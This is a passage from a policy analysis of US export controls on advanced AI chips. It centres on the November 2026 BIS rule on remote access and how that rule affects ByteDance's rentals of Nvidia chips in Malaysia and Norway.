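On the day it abandoned the rule, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement updating its earlier advisory opinions. BIS warned that a seller may need a license if it knows that a cloud company will use the chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China. A cloud company that switches chips it already has to this purpose could also need a license, as could Americans who support the training.

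This seems to describe ByteDance's rentals exactly, but the license requirement applied only if the seller, cloud company or American knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Nothing in the accounts of ByteDance's deals suggests this, so they still needed no license. The accompanying press release made the warning sound broader by mentioning both training and inference, but the statement covered only training.

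In the same statement, BIS warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses for Chinese parties, even if the companies had not broken any rules. A listing would have cut Aolani or Nscale off from Nvidia's chips, so both had reason to be careful about their Chinese customers. But the warning was so vague that a cloud company would have to guess which commercial models BIS would consider dangerous.

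Malaysia introduced its own rule on July 14, 2025. Companies now need a permit to export powerful American AI chips or move them through the country, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). If they suspect someone will misuse the chips, they must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* (2025) links the measure to concern that smugglers were using Malaysia to get around US export controls. The permit requirement does not affect ByteDance's rentals, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

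Exporters had been unsure whether they still needed a license to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that they did. It also lets legitimate data center operators keep using chips they already have until further notice.

China's Ministry of Commerce protested, accusing the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the global chip supply chain, according to *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). Trade lawyers told Liu that the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) likewise concludes that the 2023 requirement had remained fully in force.

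Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that BIS had created the problem itself by not enforcing certain controls. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) reports a claim that Chinese subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in this way. That number is hard to check because Nvidia does not publish its sales to individual subsidiaries. McGuire and the lawyers could both be right if the requirement applied the whole time but some sellers believed, or found it convenient to believe, that it did not.

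The guidance made it riskier to sell chips to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. It did not mention renting and, if anything, made renting more attractive to the company by comparison.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach in the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the EAR, to cover remote access. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access means a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction.

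Unlike the 2024 proposal, which depended on the cloud company's nationality, this bill depends on whether the chip is subject to US export rules. Nvidia's advanced chips remain subject to those rules after they leave the United States, so BIS could require a license for ByteDance's access to them whether the operator was American, British or Singaporean.

FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) predicts that the bill would stop foreign adversaries from remotely using American chips that they cannot legally buy. FDD Action is the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington. The result would depend on BIS, which would gain clear authority over remote access but would still have to decide which chips, customers and amounts of computing need a license. If BIS wrote a weak rule or none, ByteDance could continue as before.

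The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0 in April 2025, two days after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the roll call in The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a matching bill in the Senate in December 2025, but the House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

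### The dispute over restricting rentals

Supporters of restrictions, such as FDD Action, argue that renting gives Chinese companies the computing power that the export controls are supposed to deny them. They are right about the technology, because a chip does the same work whether it is rented or owned, and ByteDance can copy a model it trains in Malaysia to China. How dangerous this is depends on what the model is for. BIS wrote in its May 2025 statement that access to chips for training "has the potential to enable" Chinese military intelligence and weapons programs, but the accounts of ByteDance's rentals describe only commercial uses.

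Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a case against restricting American clouds in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a response to the chip controls of October 2023. The comment argues that few Chinese companies were likely to want controlled chips from American clouds while the gap in computing power between China and the rest of the world was small. It also argues that restrictions would push customers to foreign suppliers, speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and leave the US knowing less about Chinese AI. Some companies had similarly warned the Commerce Department that an early version of its 2024 proposal might drive foreign customers away from American clouds.

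CSET's estimate of demand no longer holds, since by March 2026 ByteDance alone was planning to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in one country. The warning about foreign suppliers is still a good argument against rules that bind only American clouds, because ByteDance could use Aolani or Nscale instead. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that applies to the chips themselves, since those companies also depend on Nvidia.

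If ByteDance lost access to Nvidia's chips everywhere, it would have to rely on Chinese ones. Nvidia sees that as a reason to allow the rentals, because they keep customers on American technology. The Biden White House also wanted the world to use American technology, but concluded that the US should attach conditions to the chips. A ban would probably have slowed ByteDance, but it would also have given the company more reason to help Huawei and other Chinese chip makers improve.

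Another argument for allowing rentals is that the US can monitor rented chips and have access to them cut off, which it cannot do with chips in China. But monitoring only works if someone is required to do it. Before November 2026, BIS did not generally require cloud companies to report their Chinese customers, and in Norway the demand for monitoring came from a lender. The argument therefore supports a reporting requirement, such as the customer lists in the AI Diffusion Rule, more than leaving rentals unregulated.

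Cutting off access stops ByteDance from using the chips, but ByteDance keeps the models it has already trained on them. The threat of a cutoff is much stronger for inference, because ByteDance needs chips every day to serve its users. That is a good reason to restrict training more tightly than inference, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done.

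## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 19, 2026, the US government began to require licenses for the kind of rental ByteDance had relied on. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that gives a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 333 B200 chips. ByteDance's cluster in Norway is about seven times that size, and the one planned in Malaysia is more than 100 times that size. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule restricts inference as well as training, but it exempts recommendation systems such as TikTok's.

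BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and BIS may still revise it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips on to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS press release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written itself.

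### What now needs a license

The new section 744.24 of the EAR applies to data centers in any foreign country, including allies such as Norway. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will be used in a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial it adopted in 2023 for purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

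BIS made the license for the chips depend on what the data center will do with them, rather than declaring remote access itself an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. BIS may have chosen this approach because Congress had not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over remote access.

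The rule also covers chips that a data center already has. Suppose an operator in Norway imports 1,000 B200s for European customers and a year later wants to rent 400 of them to ByteDance. Under the rule, this change of use counts as a transfer even though the chips don't move, so the operator needs a license first. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now holds the chips had no part in the original export.

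Data centers that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, not just apply for one. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new Nvidia chips. That is a serious threat to a growing company like Nscale, but a weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

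The rule apparently doesn't cover data centers in the United States. BIS describes it as a control on foreign data centers, and chips that Nvidia sells to an American cloud company for domestic use are not exported. ByteDance could therefore probably still rent chips in the US, as it reportedly did from Oracle in 2024.

### How much ByteDance can rent without a license

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the 12 million threshold equals about 758 H100s, 333 B200s, or 300 of the slightly faster chips in a GB200 rack. Four of these racks are just below the threshold, and five exceed it.

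| Deployment | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Four GB200 NVL72 racks | 11.5 million | 0.96 |
| Norway (Nscale) | 83 million | 7 |
| Indonesia, under consideration in March 2026 | over 250 million | over 21 |
| Malaysia (Aolani), planned | 1.3–1.4 billion | 108–120 |

Even the older chips in Malaysia may be over the threshold. In March 2026, Aolani's hardware was worth about as much as 3,000 H100s and their servers. If the hardware was mostly H100s and ByteDance rented more than about a quarter of them, Aolani needs a license to keep renting them to ByteDance.

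At $3 an hour per B200, renting a cluster just under the threshold for a year would cost about $9 million, or about 0.1% of the $7 billion in The Information's report. Such a cluster would be little use for training the largest models. 300 chips from GB200 racks, running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed models.

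The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so ByteDance could not stay under the threshold by spreading its rentals over linked sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites without such links count separately. ByteDance could replace the Norwegian cluster with seven separate sites without a license, but it would need more than 100 to replace the Malaysian one.

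Splitting chips across sites this way works much better for inference than for training. Each site can serve different users independently, whereas chips that train one large model must constantly exchange data. Linking the sites to make training practical would probably make them count as one site. This makes the threshold harder to evade for training, the use that worries BIS most.

It is less clear how the threshold works for a data center with many small Chinese customers, though this doesn't affect ByteDance's large clusters. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If BIS counts all Chinese customers together, a data center could need a license even if each customer rents only a few dozen chips. The firm considers the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power key issues for public comments.

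### The exception for recommendation systems

The license requirement for data centers has an exception for "commercial recommender systems". BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security and gives the ones used by online shops and social media companies as examples. TikTok's system for choosing videos is an obvious example, so an operator could presumably rent ByteDance thousands of chips for it without a license.

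The exception depends on how the chips are used, so owning a social media app does not by itself qualify ByteDance for it. ByteDance's chatbots and video generators are not recommendation systems. The exception also does not fit the reported purposes of the Malaysian cluster, which were AI research and serving AI to customers around the world.

A cluster used for both purposes is harder to judge. If ByteDance used 2,000 B200s for TikTok's recommendations and 1,000 to train a language model, the training alone would use three times the threshold, and the operator would need a license. If it used only 100 for training, the answer would depend on whether BIS counts the computing power used for recommendations. Leaving it out would fit BIS's reasoning, since the agency considers that use harmless. But a customer can switch chips between tasks in software, so the operator would need to check what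 ByteDance was running. Macquarie's loan already required Nscale to monitor this in Norway.

Recommendation systems can also be hard to define. They contain AI models that ByteDance has to train, and a model that learns to understand videos in order to recommend them may be useful for other products. ByteDance could do valuable AI research under the exception if BIS reads it broadly, but operators may refuse to rely on it if BIS reads it narrowly.

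The exception does not help ByteDance buy chips, because the headquarters test still applies to purchases by its foreign subsidiaries. This could affect ByteDance in Thailand, where the government approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) TikTok project in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). TikTok can fill its data centers there with ordinary servers, but suppliers need a license to sell it chips like the B200.

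### Licenses for five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS justifies this by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add others.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license, but their suppliers must file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore bring Blackwell chips into Malaysia without a license, while Aolani, which is headquartered in Singapore, cannot. But if the American company rents ByteDance more than the threshold, it needs a license under the data center requirement.

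Aolani's planned expansion shows how the two requirements differ. The company wants to install 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027. Its suppliers will need a license for every chip they send to Malaysia. The Philippines is not among the five countries, so chips sent there will need a license only if Aolani will use them in a data center that serves Chinese customers above the threshold.

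The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, removing its national caps and its control on model weights. ByteDance may therefore need a licensed operator to train a model in Malaysia, but the new rule does not replace the control that would have required a license to copy the finished model to China. BIS kept the provision that extends US export controls to advanced chips made abroad. Without it, BIS would have much less power over the Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

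### The dispute over earlier rentals

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that Chinese companies used remotely before November 2026. This matters to Nvidia, Aolani and Nscale because BIS can penalize a company for past violations even if the company now stops the practice or gets a license.

The case against the earlier rentals probably depends on the headquarters test, which covers chips sent abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. If Aolani ordered 500 racks because ByteDance had agreed to rent all of them, BIS could argue that the racks were for ByteDance. In the new rule, BIS calls the data center requirement "a logical extension of existing controls".

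There are good reasons to doubt this argument. BIS's example in the older regulation was a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China, not a Chinese customer of another company's cloud. BIS also told providers in 2009 and 2014 that remote access was not an export. If the headquarters test had already covered such rentals, BIS would have had little need for a new requirement.

The lawyers' position is strongest for a case like the one in Norway, where Nscale borrowed money to buy the chips and runs the data center itself. It would be weaker if a Chinese customer had paid for the chips or decided who else could use them. It is still unclear who paid for the Malaysian racks, so Aolani and its suppliers may be at greater risk in an investigation than Nscale.

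### The first effects on ByteDance and its suppliers

On November 19, Bloomberg reported that Nscale would have to apply for a license to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. Nscale declined to comment, and ByteDance did not immediately respond, according to Faisal. Losing ByteDance would hurt Nscale less than it would have in 2025, when ByteDance provided 73% of its revenue. Nscale expects its largest customer's share of revenue to fall below 20% in 2026 as its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic grow. Moonshot AI, another Chinese AI developer, canceled a $150 million rental of Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the rule came out.

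On November 28, an industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia had also temporarily paused server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and had notified partners including Dell and Supermicro. This unnamed person is the only source for the pause, but it would be a sensible precaution while Nvidia works out which buyers need a license. If it lasts, it could delay Aolani's expansion in Malaysia.

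On December 2, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Two sources in the story, which AsiaOne carried as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), say ByteDance will spend more on chips of its own design and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. The companies had not decided how much to move because they did not yet know how strictly the US would enforce the rule. ByteDance did not respond to Reuters. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on November 18 that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

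ByteDance was already turning to Chinese chips before November. In June, analysts expected its growing AI budget to benefit smaller Chinese chip makers such as Iluvatar CoreX (Liu, 2026, *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?*). *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the company has also used Chinese chips to complete pre-training of its Seed-OSS models, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. ByteDance can therefore train at least some models without Nvidia, though not necessarily as quickly or cheaply, and Chinese chips may not be able to replace a cluster of 36,000 Blackwells.

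Supply is a more immediate problem. Reuters' sources said Chinese factories could not keep up with demand. The November rule worsens the shortage by also tightening the conditions under which foreign factories can make advanced chips for Chinese designers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some of these designers' orders. ByteDance may therefore find it hard to obtain more of its own chips just as it loses access to Nvidia's. Smaller developers already report delays. Moonshot warned that without overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

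### Objections to the rule's design

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about BIS's capacity to enforce the rule. BIS inspectors can count the racks in a building, but the count doesn't show who is using the chips over the internet. The rule leaves much of the work of identifying users to sellers and data centers, which must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements.

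Hidden ownership will make these investigations difficult. In Norway, outsiders learned of ByteDance's role only because journalists linked it to Nscale's customer Spring. An operator usually knows more than outsiders do about a tenant that pays it millions of dollars, and it cannot escape the rule by ignoring warning signs. But a Chinese company could rent through a middleman whose real owners are harder to find. The rule will probably work well against ByteDance, which is famous and needs very large clusters, but less well against small, little-known companies.

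The rule's defenders think it was long overdue. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, says that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". But the rule isn't a complete ban, because BIS can approve rentals case by case. It will work almost like one if BIS refuses most applications. If BIS approves most of them, ByteDance will lose little except time and privacy, and the US government will learn who rents the chips and where.

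Some of the economic harm falls on the countries that host the data centers. Yicai Global reports that lenders have delayed extending loans to a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients. An AI chip industry insider told the outlet that construction in the region would probably slow. Operators may look for other customers or install Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's.

The license requirement for five countries is harder to justify than the one for data centers if the aim is only to stop unlicensed rentals to Chinese companies. The data center requirement already covers those rentals everywhere, while the country requirement also burdens a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers. BIS defends the country requirement by citing smuggling, a real concern in Malaysia, which introduced its own export permit in 2025. But the exclusion for American companies gives them an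 advantage over local competitors that may guard their chips just as carefully.
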